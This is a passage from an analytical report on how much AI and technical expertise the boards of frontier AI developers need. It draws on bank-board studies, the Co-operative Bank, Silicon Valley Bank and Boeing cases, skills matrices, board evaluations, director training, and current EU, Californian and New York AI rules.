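Fernandes and Fich (2009) found the opposite at 398 American banks. Banks whose outside directors had more financial experience had better share returns in the crisis, were less likely to fail and needed less bailout money. Minton and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the studies used different banks, controls and measures. Fernandes and Fich averaged the directors' years of banking experience, whereas Minton and colleagues counted anyone with a background in finance, including accountants and professors. Directors may well learn caution from many years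 of lending that they would not learn from a finance degree.

A later version of the Fernandes and Fich study, summarised by Hau and colleagues, separates internal from external experience. Internal experience, apparently meaning experience gained at the bank itself, was associated with the benefits, while the results for external experience were unclear. If this is right, it is another reason to appoint experts well before a difficult decision.

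Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, followed 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk and performed no better. German cooperative banks are smaller and simpler than the banks in these studies, but this result is closer to that of Minton and colleagues. Froneberg and colleagues suspect that the entrepreneurs on the cooperative banks' boards were overconfident.

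### Skills in common

Supporters of an individual standard can point to a study of the skills directors share. Since 2010, listed companies in the United States have had to explain why they nominated each director. In *Director Skill Sets*, Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren (2018) searched these explanations for words and phrases that indicated any of 20 skills, from finance and law to manufacturing and technology. For example, J.C. Penney, a department store chain, said it valued a university president for his experience of running a complicated organisation and communicating with younger customers, among other things.

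Adams and colleagues studied 1,031 companies between 2010 and 2013, excluding banks and utilities, with 3,218 yearly observations in total. They found that the average director had about three skills. Every board had a director with finance and accounting skills, but only 34% had one with legal skills and 28% had one with risk management skills. Boards differed mainly in how varied their skills were.

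Companies whose directors had more skills in common performed better, as measured by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Adams and colleagues think that directors need common ground to make good decisions. A chief executive and a lawyer may complement each other, but they approach problems differently and may not always follow each other's reasoning. Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Raheja (2012) had similarly reported that companies were worth less when their directors' expertise and incentives differed more.

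These results fit the laboratory finding that facts known to only one member of a group often go unused. They are weaker evidence that every director needs basic knowledge of every field, because the skills directors share may not be the relevant ones. Nine retired chief executives would have many skills in common but might know nothing about testing an AI model. Tobin's Q also reflects what investors expect to earn, so a board that was good at preventing harm to outsiders might not have a higher Tobin's Q as a result.

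### Three directors who know technology

The most specific claim about how many knowledgeable directors a board needs comes from a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2019 its researchers searched the biographies of directors at large US-listed companies for 275 terms that suggested an understanding of digital technology. They called a board "digitally savvy" if at least three directors had that understanding. About 24% of boards qualified, and their companies performed roughly 30% better than others on several measures. Companies with only one or two such directors had no advantage. A board chair told the researchers that when there were two, "they talked mostly to each other".

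*Digitally Savvy Boards*, a 2025 update by Woerner, repeats the analysis on 2024 data. By the old criteria, 72% of boards were now savvy, and there was no statistically significant link with financial performance. The researchers then changed the keywords to cover newer technology, including all types of AI, and kept the rule of three. By these criteria, 26% of the 2,788 companies had savvy boards. Their return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' funds) averaged 10.9 percentage points above that of their industries, while the other companies averaged 3.8 points below.

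The word "drive" is too strong in the title of a later article by the same group, *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*. A profitable company can more easily attract a well-known technologist, and the companies with savvy boards were also far larger than average for their industries. The researchers chose new keywords after the old ones had stopped working, so the 2024 result may show only that successful companies are quick to add the latest terms to their directors' biographies. The update also kept the earlier study's threshold of three without reporting a new test of it.

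Still, the rule of three is plausible, and it fits the earlier arithmetic, in which each additional specialist made it easier to win a majority. Boards in the MIT sample averaged about ten members, so three directors with relevant knowledge would be nearly a third of the board. That is more than most collective standards require but far less than the whole board.

Other recent counts of AI expertise are lower than MIT's. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites a report that 13% of S&P 500 companies have at least one director with AI-related expertise. According to Business Chief (2026), the Conference Board, a business research group, found that 2.7% of directors at S&P 500 companies disclose any. These figures are hard to reconcile with MIT's finding that 26% of a broader group of companies have three AI-savvy directors, unless "savvy" means much less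 than "expert". Directors' opinions of their own boards are closer to the lower figures. In a McKinsey survey that Axios also cites, 66% said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI.

### Companies choose directors to suit their risks

All of these studies compare companies that chose their own directors, and a company's choice depends on its business. A bank that plans to trade complicated securities has good reason to recruit someone who understands them. If it later loses money, the expert's presence will seem linked to the loss, even if the loss would have been larger without them.

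This can be misleading. Suppose that half of 100 banks have risky businesses and the other half are plain lenders, and that a financial expert always cuts losses by a fifth. Most of the risky banks hire an expert, and most of the plain lenders don't.

| | Banks with an expert | Average loss with an expert | Average loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky banks | 40 of 50 | 8 | 10 |
| Plain lenders | 10 of 50 | 1.6 | 2 |
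| All banks | 50 of 100 | 6.7 | 3.6 |

Experts help at both kinds of bank, but a researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that they nearly double losses. Researchers therefore control for bank size, property lending and whatever else they can measure, but a board's appetite for risk is especially hard to observe. Minton and colleagues concede that banks with a high appetite for risk might have done even worse without their experts. But they looked for signs that powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve their plans, and found none.

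The bias can also run the other way, as it may in the MIT work, where companies could have succeeded first and appointed knowledgeable directors afterwards. Hau and colleagues ask why better-performing banks would pay for competent boards if those boards contributed nothing. Perhaps good managers both run good banks and like having knowledgeable people around them.

A rule that forced some companies to change their boards and left similar companies alone would give better evidence, but no such rule seems to have produced a useful comparison yet. Ferreira and colleagues found that a bank's country explains much of how independent its board is, but very little of how much banking experience its directors have. Germany's 2009 law barely changed the boards it covered. Even a good experiment on banks would provide little direct evidence about AI developers, which are few and have a much shorter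 history. The studies give some reason to think that directors' knowledge affects what a company does, but no reason to assume that it always makes the company more cautious.

### The Co-operative Bank

Investigations of single failures can show who knew what, but not how often something goes wrong. In June 2013 the Co-operative Bank, a British lender that belonged to a customer-owned group of shops and other businesses, announced that it was £1.5 billion short of capital. The bank and its parent asked Sir Christopher Kelly, a former senior civil servant, to find out why.

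In *Failings in Management and Governance* (2014), Kelly traced much of the Co-operative Bank's capital shortfall to its 2009 merger with Britannia, a building society whose commercial property loans the bank had examined only superficially. Kelly also criticised the board for having too little banking experience and for not challenging the executives strongly enough.

The bank's chairman from 2010 was Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister who had worked in a bank for a few years early in his career. The regulator knew that he had little experience and, as one of its officials later told Parliament, asked for two deputy chairmen who had more. It was in effect applying a collective standard, in which the deputies made up for what the chairman lacked. In November 2013 a parliamentary committee asked Flowers, who had by then left the bank, how large its assets were. He said about £3 billion, but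 the correct figure was about £47 billion.

Even a very light individual standard should have kept Flowers from becoming chairman. But the merger came before his chairmanship, so testing him in 2010 would not have prevented the bad loans. A director who knew commercial property lending might have asked in 2009 who had checked Britannia's loans and how many they had checked. A collective standard would have put such a person on the board, provided that it listed property lending among the skills needed by a bank about to buy property loans. The other directors would then have had to understand why the answer mattered. A mixed standard therefore fits this case best, and the regulator's arrangement of a lay chairman with expert deputies fits it badly.

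### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took in large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank's parent company, published a review of the failure that April. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wrote in the introduction that the board "failed to oversee senior leadership and hold them accountable". The review also found that the bank had removed hedges against rising interest rates. When the bank's own measures showed too much risk, managers changed the assumptions behind them rather than fully dealing with the risk. Several commentators have blamed the failure on the directors' lack of banking expertise.

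A director with a rating of 1 could know that bond prices fall when interest rates rise, which is about as basic as the difference between short-term and long-term debt in the Centro case. Asking why the risk figures had improved when the bonds had not changed probably requires a rating of 2. But the Federal Reserve also found that managers had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, and directors cannot question a change they don't know about. A specialist in interest-rate risk would have known which figures to ask for, so a collective standard was more likely to reveal the problem. An individual standard would have helped the other directors see how serious it was.

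Something similar could happen at a frontier AI developer. If a model scores too high on a test for a dangerous capability, managers could strengthen the safeguards, or they could revise the test or the threshold. The revision may be justified, but directors who see only the final score couldn't tell whether it was.

### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing's engineers had made faulty technical assumptions and that its managers had not been open about them.

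The fullest public account of the board's part came from a shareholders' lawsuit against the directors. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and had no procedure that required managers to report safety problems to it. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claim to proceed, taking these allegations as true, as courts do at that stage.

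Boeing's board included people who knew aviation, such as David Calhoun, who had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, and Lawrence Kellner, who had been chief executive of Continental Airlines. The board would have passed a collective standard that required two directors with deep knowledge of the industry. It might also have done well on an individual standard, since any director of an aircraft manufacturer can understand that a crash is a warning. Neither standard would have revealed that the board had no regular way of hearing about safety problems, and competence does not help directors with problems they don't hear about. At most, a director with a background in aviation safety might have noticed that reports of such problems never arrived.

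Boeing set up a board safety committee in 2019. To settle the lawsuit, it agreed in 2021 to keep at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, the same number as in MIT's research. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The next month, a group of experts described a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture in a report to the Federal Aviation Administration.

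The new directors may have made a difference, since nobody knows how many faults the committee prevented. But they could act on a missing bolt only if several layers of managers passed on word of careless work.

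## Skills matrices, board evaluations and induction training

Boeing could promise a court three directors with relevant experience because a CV lists a person's experience. It is much harder to check whether a director understands a safety report or a model's test results, but both the individual and the collective standard depend on someone checking. Boards rely mainly on three tools. A skills matrix records which directors know what, a board evaluation reviews how the board works, and induction training is meant to teach new directors what they don't yet know.

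### Making a skills matrix

A board should first choose the fields of its skills matrix, based on the decisions it expects to face. If it starts from its directors' CVs, it will list what they already know and find no gaps. ESMA and EBA give EU banks a list of subjects. Australia's rule is looser. Recommendation 2.2 of the governance principles for companies on the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) is that a company should publish the mix of skills its board "currently has or is looking to achieve", so a company could apparently comply by listing skills it only hopes to recruit.

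A matrix can list too many skills. *Board Skills in Focus* (Biggins, Hall and Watkins, 2026) covers the matrices of the ASX50, an index of 50 of Australia's largest listed companies, for the financial years 2021 to 2025. In 2025 the average matrix had 11 skills and the longest had 27. Rating ten directors on 27 skills produces 270 ratings, which nobody is likely to check one by one. One company cut its list from 35 skills to 11 in a single year.

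A short skills matrix needs broad headings. Under a heading like "technology", a supermarket's former head of IT counts the same as someone who knows how to test a frontier model. A frontier AI developer should probably have separate rows for model testing and safeguards, even if it has to merge other rows to make room.

The *Board Composition and Skills Matrix* (2025) from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) covers a board of 13 and rates four directors "expert" and three "substantial" in technology and innovation. An expert needs a substantial career in senior or professional roles and a tertiary qualification, such as a degree. The lower rating requires only considerable experience "and/or tertiary qualifications", so a computing degree from 1985 seems to be enough. These definitions describe careers, which makes them easy to check, but they don't show what a director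 understands today. The Dutch pension funds' levels, which describe what a member can do, are closer to what a board needs to know.

Companies also use different words for skill levels. According to Biggins and colleagues, the most common scale in the ASX50 runs from "awareness" through "practised" to "high", but only 23% of the companies that grade their directors use it. An investor can't tell whether "high" at one company is a higher level than "expert" at another.

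Directors often fill in the ratings on a skills matrix themselves. AICD's consulting service for boards, for example, offers online surveys covering individual directors' performance and skills. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 earlier meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their own abilities and their measured performance. Self-ratings thus account for only about 8% of the variance in performance (0.29²). They were more accurate when the ability was specific and the task was familiar and simple, but "AI" on a board's matrix is usually broad, unfamiliar and complex.

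### Checking the ratings

Under the draft EU guidelines, a bank must ask for proof of a member's information where necessary and validate it "to the extent possible". These checks can reveal a false degree or an invented job, but they cannot reveal that an honest director overestimates what she learned from a genuine degree or job.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, has proposed stricter rules for skills matrices. Under its draft standard of June 2026, as Biggins and colleagues describe it, each matrix would need clear criteria and a rating scale that can be "measured and verified". The board would also have to show what it is doing about any gap.

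A frontier developer could measure technical understanding by giving each director a short test report with faults planted in it. Suppose there are three faults and a director must find at least two to pass. A director who notices each fault 80% of the time would pass about 90% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³), and one who notices each fault 30% of the time would pass about 22% of the time. With five faults and a pass mark of three, they would pass about 94% and 16% of the time. This assumes that finding one fault doesn't help a director find the next, and that the planted faults resemble real ones.

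Some directors would find a test of their AI knowledge insulting, and a few good candidates might refuse to take it. But the Dutch regulator already interviews pension trustees before they can join a board, and the test could be part of such an interview. The case for testing is strongest for directors whom the board will treat as its AI experts, because colleagues who can't judge their answers are likely to defer to them. An outside specialist would have to set and mark the test, since the other directors can't reliably assess knowledge they lack.

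### A filled matrix

In this invented example, the five directors of Board E rated themselves from 0 to 3 on the scale used earlier. An outside specialist then questioned each of them about frontier models. Each cell shows the self-rating followed by the specialist's rating.

| Director | Background | Technical | Security | Policy | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | ran a cloud software company | 3 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
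| E2 | former regulator | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| E3 | investor | 2 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| E4 | retired general | 1 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| E5 | economist | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

None of the directors lied. E1 knows a great deal about software but has never tested a model, and E4 commanded people who defended networks without doing it himself. How much of the problem a reader would notice depends on how the board sums up the table:

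| Summary | Self-rated | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| Technical field, directors with a tick (1 or more) | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Technical field, average | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Technical field, directors rated 2 or more | 3 | 0 |
| All four fields, average | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Ticks hide almost all of the gap, because four of the five directors still have one for technical knowledge after the check, although none of them could question a tester closely. The overall average also falls only a little, because strong commercial and policy ratings offset weak technical ones.

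Board E's self-ratings would meet a mixed standard that required every director to score at least 1 and two directors to score at least 2 in each field. By the specialist's ratings, the board fails both parts because E2 and E3 each have a zero, nobody reaches 2 in the technical field, and only E1 does in security. The same board can therefore pass or fail either standard depending on who rates the directors.

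Once a board finds a gap like this, it needs a remedy and a date. According to Huertas, Wilkowski and Baumann, in *EBA and ESMA consultation on revised joint Guidelines on the suitability assessment*, the technical standards that the EBA has drafted for large banks require both. If a new member's knowledge has minor weaknesses, the bank must arrange training that ends within six months of the appointment. The easiest way to close a gap on paper is to reword the field, for example by changing "model testing" to "technology and innovation", which would make E1 count as an expert again.

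The board also has to decide what it may approve in the meantime. One skill that ESMA and EBA suggest looking for in a bank's directors is withholding consent from a new product whose risks they cannot gauge because they do not understand its "architecture, principles or basic assumptions". If Board E followed that advice, it would postpone its next release or bring in outside help before approving it. Few chief executives would welcome a director with this skill, but it is probably one of the most useful on the list.

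### How far to trust published skills

Nobody appears to have tested a large group of directors and compared the results with the skills their companies publish for them, so the evidence that companies overstate those skills is indirect. In the ASX50, nine companies mentioned cybersecurity in their skills matrices in 2021 and 31 did in 2025. None mentioned AI in 2021. Biggins and colleagues report that 2% did in 2022 and 16% in 2025, mostly in the description of a broader skill such as "technology and innovation".

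Some of these boards will have recruited new directors or trained the ones they had. But a company can also add "including AI" to a description without any director learning anything, and an outsider cannot tell which has happened. The conflicting American counts of boards with AI knowledge show the same weakness.

An accurate matrix can still mislead if it leaves out directors' names. The most detailed style that Biggins and colleagues found gives the number of directors at each level in each skill without identifying them. Board D, described earlier, would publish the same table if two directors held all its deep knowledge, so investors could not tell which version of the board would suffer more from a resignation.

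Regulators have backed away from requiring companies to say which directors have particular skills. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that companies disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise, but it dropped the requirement from its final rule in 2023. In Australia, an earlier draft of new ASX principles raised the possibility of disclosing individual directors' skills, and companies objected. The draft that ASX (2026) published in July would instead have each board decide what collective skills, knowledge and experience it needs, assess whether it has them, and disclose how it made the assessment and the result.

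This draft would no longer require companies to publish a matrix, although AICD's *ASX releases draft 5th edition Corporate Governance Principles & Recommendations* (2026) notes that the explanatory material still describes one as a relevant tool. The consultation closed on 14 September, and companies would first report under the new edition for financial years ending in June 2028 or later. Disclosing the process may be an improvement, since an investor could learn that directors had rated themselves, but disclosing the outcome may produce little more than a statement that the board is satisfied with its skills.

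Companies do have one reason not to exaggerate their directors' skills. Biggins and colleagues describe a 2026 Australian judgment, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier*, in which the court closely examined what a company had published about its governance. They warn that courts could judge directors against their company's statements about their skills. A director whose company rates her "high" in AI may then struggle to argue that she couldn't have been expected to understand a test report. This risk could lead companies to fill in their matrices more honestly, but lawyers may also advise them to write vaguer ones.

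### Board evaluations

Board evaluations are meant to assess whether directors use what they know, which even a perfectly accurate skills matrix would not show. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, a listed company should review the performance of its board, committees, chair and individual directors every year. Companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest on the London market, should bring in an outside reviewer at least every three years. They should name the reviewer and disclose any other connection the reviewer has with the company or its directors.

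Under the current ASX principles in Australia, a company should have a process for evaluating the board, its committees and each director, and should disclose whether an evaluation took place. It can therefore follow the principles without publishing any of the findings.

| | Self-review | External review |
|---|---|---|
| Usual evidence | questionnaires, a discussion led by the chair | interviews, board papers, minutes and sometimes a meeting |
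| Can reveal | late papers, too little time, a director who never prepares | who speaks, who defers to whom, whether the chair invites doubt |
| Tends to miss | anything the directors don't know they are missing | whether the technical discussion was any good |
| Main pressure to be kind | colleagues have to keep working together | the chair commissions the review and the reviewer would like the next one |

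An outside reviewer can see how directors behave in a meeting, which matters a great deal because groups in laboratory studies often ignored facts that only one member had. A reviewer watching Board D discuss a release could notice that the chief executive always speaks first, or that the director with security expertise stays silent. But most reviewers are specialists in boards, not in AI. A reviewer might well praise Board E for spending an hour asking lively questions about a test report, even if every question missed the fault in it.

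An older concern is whether reviewers are independent, since some firms that review boards also recruit directors or executives, sometimes for the same clients. In 2018, after several large corporate failures, the UK government asked the body now called the Chartered Governance Institute to look for ways to improve external evaluations. The institute's 2021 review recommended a voluntary code of practice for reviewers rather than regulation. Such a code may help a conscientious chair choose a good reviewer, but it does little to stop a chair who wants a lenient one from hiring one.

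Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of boards have a serious gap in knowledge. A self-review reports the gap on 20% of those boards and wrongly reports one on 5% of the others. If a self-review reports no gap, the chance that the board has one is still about 27% (0.24 ÷ 0.905). If an external reviewer reports 60% of the gaps, with false alarms on 10% of sound boards, a clean report lowers the chance to 16%. But if the reviewer leaves half of all such criticisms out of the final report to keep the client happy, a clean report lowers the chance only to 24%. On these figures, an external review is worth paying for only if the reviewer includes her criticisms in the report.

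Directors seem to know more about one another's weaknesses than their evaluations reveal. In *Board Member Competencies for the AI World*, a podcast from the US law firm Mintz, the lawyer Ginny Johnson calls for franker evaluations to overcome "toxic niceness". The host cites a figure from Johnson's paper, that 93% of leaders polled would replace at least one person on their board, and says that by some counts fewer than 10% of seats change hands. These figures are second-hand, and executives would not be neutral judges of the directors who oversee them. Still, if dissatisfaction is anywhere near that common, most evaluations have little effect on who sits on the board.

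There is also little good evidence that evaluations improve boards' decisions. Companies that commission thorough reviews probably differ in other ways from those that don't, and outsiders rarely see the results. The UK's Financial Reporting Council has repeatedly urged companies to say more about the outcomes of their reviews and what they did next.

A frontier developer could make its board evaluation more informative by having the reviewer reconstruct one past release decision. The reviewer would read the papers the directors had, list the questions they asked, and have a specialist in model testing judge which important questions nobody raised. ESMA and EBA already propose a version of this for banks, which would have to consider whether their boards' decisions have demonstrated enough understanding of money-laundering and ESG risks. Reconstructing a decision gives better evidence of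 competence than a rating, but one decision is a small sample, and the company would have to let an outsider see confidential test results.

### Induction and continuing training

If a sitting director lacks the necessary skills, training is usually the only remedy short of replacement. Under the draft EU guidelines, new members of a bank's management body must receive key information within a month, complete their induction within six months, and reach the required knowledge and skills within a year. The induction programme must cover the bank's structure and risks, technology risks, and how the bank itself uses AI.

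New members can vote in the meantime. If a frontier developer worked to the same deadlines and released a major model every three months, a new director might vote on two releases before finishing induction and four within the first year. A company can shorten this period by starting the training before the appointment, which ESMA and EBA prefer where possible.

One proposal for banks would add safeguards for board members appointed by a regional or local elected body, since the bank has no say in choosing them. These include a tailored programme of up to six months and closer monitoring of the member's decisions. Frontier developers could usefully do the same for directors appointed by a large investor, whom their boards do not choose either.

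Two other EU laws make learning a personal duty for directors. Article 20 of the NIS2 Directive, which covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, requires members of management bodies to follow training so that they know enough to identify risks and assess how the organisation manages them. NIS2 does not cover AI developers as such, though it may cover one that sells cloud computing. Article 5 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires directors of financial firms to keep up the knowledge of technology risk mentioned earlier, "including by following specific training on a regular basis".

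Under NIS2, a certificate of attendance is good evidence that a director has done what the law requires, even if she paid no attention during the course, whereas under DORA attendance is only part of the duty. An inspector applying DORA would also have to find out what the director knows. In practice, a supervisor with hundreds of firms to examine may accept the certificates as enough in both cases.

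The European Banking Federation objects to the amount of detail in the EU draft on training and would prefer a general obligation to devote sufficient resources to it. It worries that implied numerical benchmarks will lead to box-ticking, and this is partly justified. Banks would have to take account of industry figures on training budgets and days, which in the draft date from 2015, and such figures show very little about what directors learned. But the federation's alternative would also measure spending, and it would remove the deadlines, which are the most useful part of the draft.

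### What pension trustees show

The UK's Pensions Regulator has long experience with this kind of duty. It provides a free online course, the Trustee toolkit, to help trustees meet theirs, and expects new trustees to complete it. The modules cover subjects such as the trustee's role and investment, and include questions that test what trustees have learned. The toolkit would be a sensible model for a course for AI developers' directors, since it teaches all trustees the same basics and records who has finished.

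The regulator also commissions surveys of pension schemes, in which large schemes have tended to do better on governance than small ones. This fits the idea that organisations with more money and staff find it easier to train people. But the surveys mostly rely on one respondent's account of the scheme. A trustee who misunderstands funding may sincerely report that her board understands it well, so a good survey result, like a good self-rating on a skills matrix, is weak evidence of knowledge.

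Trustees can be tested directly. In a 2006 study by Clark, Caerlewy-Smith and Marshall, UK trustees solved problems relevant to investment, and their performance varied considerably. No regulator seems to run such tests regularly. They would cost more than a survey, but testing a few hundred trustees would show whether the toolkit works, and bank directors could be tested the same way.

### What training has been shown to achieve

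Direct evidence on training for directors is scarce, so the best available comes from other groups. The nearest equivalent is financial education, which also tries to give ordinary people a working knowledge of a specialised subject. Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022), in *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors*, combined 76 randomised experiments and found that courses improved both knowledge and behaviour. The effect on knowledge was about as large as in teaching other subjects, and the effect on behaviour was smaller. But an earlier meta-analysis by Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer (2014) found that such courses explained only 0.1% of the variation in financial behaviour, and that even long ones had a negligible effect after 20 months.

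The two results are compatible, since courses do teach people things but much of the benefit may disappear unless they soon use what they have learned. Directors would have more chances to practise than most students if the course came shortly before a decision that needs it. A module on capability thresholds is probably most useful in the month before a release vote.

Cybersecurity training gives less reason for optimism. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) tested about 19,500 employees of a large American hospital system over eight months with simulated phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link. The failure rate among trained staff was only 1.7 percentage points lower than among untrained staff. Having recently taken the compulsory annual course made no significant difference. Spotting a fake email in a busy inbox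 is a different skill from questioning an executive in a meeting, so the result may not carry over to directors. Still, it suggests that attending an annual course is very weak evidence of changed behaviour.

The individual standard should be judged largely by how much training improves directors' ability to recognise a sound warning, because a lone expert's success in the earlier model depended heavily on that ability. None of these studies measures anything like this improvement. A company could measure it cheaply by asking directors to judge test reports, some sound and some faulty, before and after the course. It should also check that directors have not simply become more suspicious of every report, which would not make them better at telling good evidence from bad.

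### How soon AI training goes out of date

If the EU's induction deadline for banks applied to frontier AI developers, a director who joined a developer's board on 1 March 2026 would have had until 1 September to finish induction. OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity that same day. Training slides prepared in the spring would probably have treated that level as a possibility, but by the end of the course OpenAI's directors had to judge safeguards for a model that had reached it.

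Some parts of a course go out of date much faster than others. Suppose a fifth of what is still correct in directors' knowledge of current models and laws goes out of date each quarter. About 41% would still hold after a year (0.8⁴), and about 7% after three years. If the basic ideas went out of date at only 2% a quarter, about 78% would still hold after three years. The warning about low scores from weak tests, for example, will probably hold for a long time.

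Induction should mostly cover the basic ideas and questions that directors can reuse from one model to the next. Current facts belong in a short briefing before each major decision. The official notes to Germany's law implementing NIS2 treat training at least every three years as regular. That interval may suit the general principles of cybersecurity, but it would be far too long for training on the abilities of frontier models.

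Johnson, the lawyer on the Mintz podcast, doubts that even quarterly board meetings are frequent enough given the speed of change. She also thinks that every director needs continuing education in AI, and that appointing a single expert as a formality doesn't work. These are opinions, but the Astra case supports her point about speed. Executives who write the board's briefings will still decide what directors hear, so an outside specialist should prepare at least some of those briefings.

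### Which standard each tool can serve

A skills matrix is best suited to the collective standard, as long as it names the director behind each rating and the board looks at the highest few ratings in each field. Australia's draft principles use a matrix, or something similar, for that purpose. A matrix can also serve the individual standard if the board looks at the lowest ratings, but those ratings have to come from an independent assessor, because directors who know very little are badly placed to recognise it.

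Induction mainly serves the individual standard. It can plausibly move a director from 0 to 1 and, with practice, part of the way to 2. It cannot produce a specialist before the next release, so a board that lacks one has to recruit. The same Australian draft recommendation combines a collective skills assessment with induction for every new director.

Board evaluations are better at showing whether a specialist's knowledge reaches her colleagues than at measuring the AI competence of each director or of the board as a whole, which they do only indirectly. Rules about board composition can't guarantee that knowledge is shared, so even a board that meets both standards needs an evaluation.

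Skills matrices, board evaluations and induction training, as companies normally use them, don't give reliable evidence that directors would notice a serious fault in a test they have not seen before. Exercises with planted faults and reconstructions of past decisions come closest, but neither has a track record with boards. The evidence is weakest for a director who is the board's only specialist in a field. The other directors can't judge her knowledge, she has good reason to rate herself highly, and a short course would teach her nothing. Until an outsider has questioned her, a score of 3 in the skills matrix shows mainly that the board trusts her.

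## What AI rules ask of boards, and who sits on them now

In the EU, a banking supervisor can reject a director who does not know enough about banking. The main AI rules in the EU, California and New York do not give any authority similar power over the directors of frontier AI developers. They require these companies to manage severe risks, and some name a body that should oversee the work, but none sets a competence standard for individual directors or for the board as a whole.

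### Committees without entry requirements

The AI rule that covers boards in the most detail is the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it in 2025, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories must assign oversight of their risk management to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. A smaller company may assign this to a single director. The board must also ensure that the people who manage the risks have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

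The code requires outside evaluators who examine a model to have significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience of evaluating models. It sets no such requirement for the directors who read their reports. Writing a report takes more knowledge than reading one, but the Centro case shows that directors need some knowledge to understand what they read.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe the internal governance practices that make sure they follow it. Each company chooses its own practices. The act involves directors through a whistleblower provision, which requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously and to share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors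 at least once a quarter.

That provision deals with a failing like Boeing's, where directors had no regular way of hearing about safety problems, but it doesn't help directors judge what they hear. If an engineer reports that the testers gave up too soon, Board A's policy specialist will get the same report as the technical specialist but will still have to ask her whether it matters.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles the Californian law and likewise sets no qualification for directors. Its enforcement may differ, though, because the state is putting the new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already requires the boards of banks and insurers to have "sufficient understanding" of cybersecurity. The office could use that requirement as a model if it ever writes rules on governance.

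On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Even if it could be, a company could easily form the committee from its existing directors.

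The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen have proposed making a safety committee mandatory. Most of the developers scored in December 2025 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had no risk committee at board level, so the proposal would have some effect. But the paper's scoring on board oversight mostly concerns whether such a committee exists and what it oversees. A committee of retired bankers would presumably earn the same mark as a committee of experienced model testers with the same powers.

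American stock exchanges already set a competence rule for audit committees. Nasdaq's listing rules set a low minimum for every member, who must be able to read and understand basic financial statements, and require at least one member to have a background in finance or accounting, or something comparable. Anthropic became subject to these rules when it listed its shares in November 2026, so its directors must meet a competence standard to sit on the audit committee but not to sit on the safety and risk committee. OpenAI would be in the same position if it listed, which it has ruled out for 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

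A lawmaker could adapt the audit rule with very few changes. Every member of a safety committee would have to be able to understand a model's test report, and at least one would need experience of running such tests. But model testing still has few settled conventions, so a court would struggle to decide whether a director had met the minimum standard. Requiring only one expert is also weak, because people who were alone in supporting the right answer seldom prevailed in laboratory experiments.

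### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has two boards. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, the company that sells the products. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The two boards have mostly the same members. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security practices in both organisations.

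In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's board had eight members: Bret Taylor (the chair), Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. In July the Foundation added two heads of financial companies, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September. Nine of the eleven vote on the Group's board, and Kolter and Christiano attend its meetings as non-voting observers.

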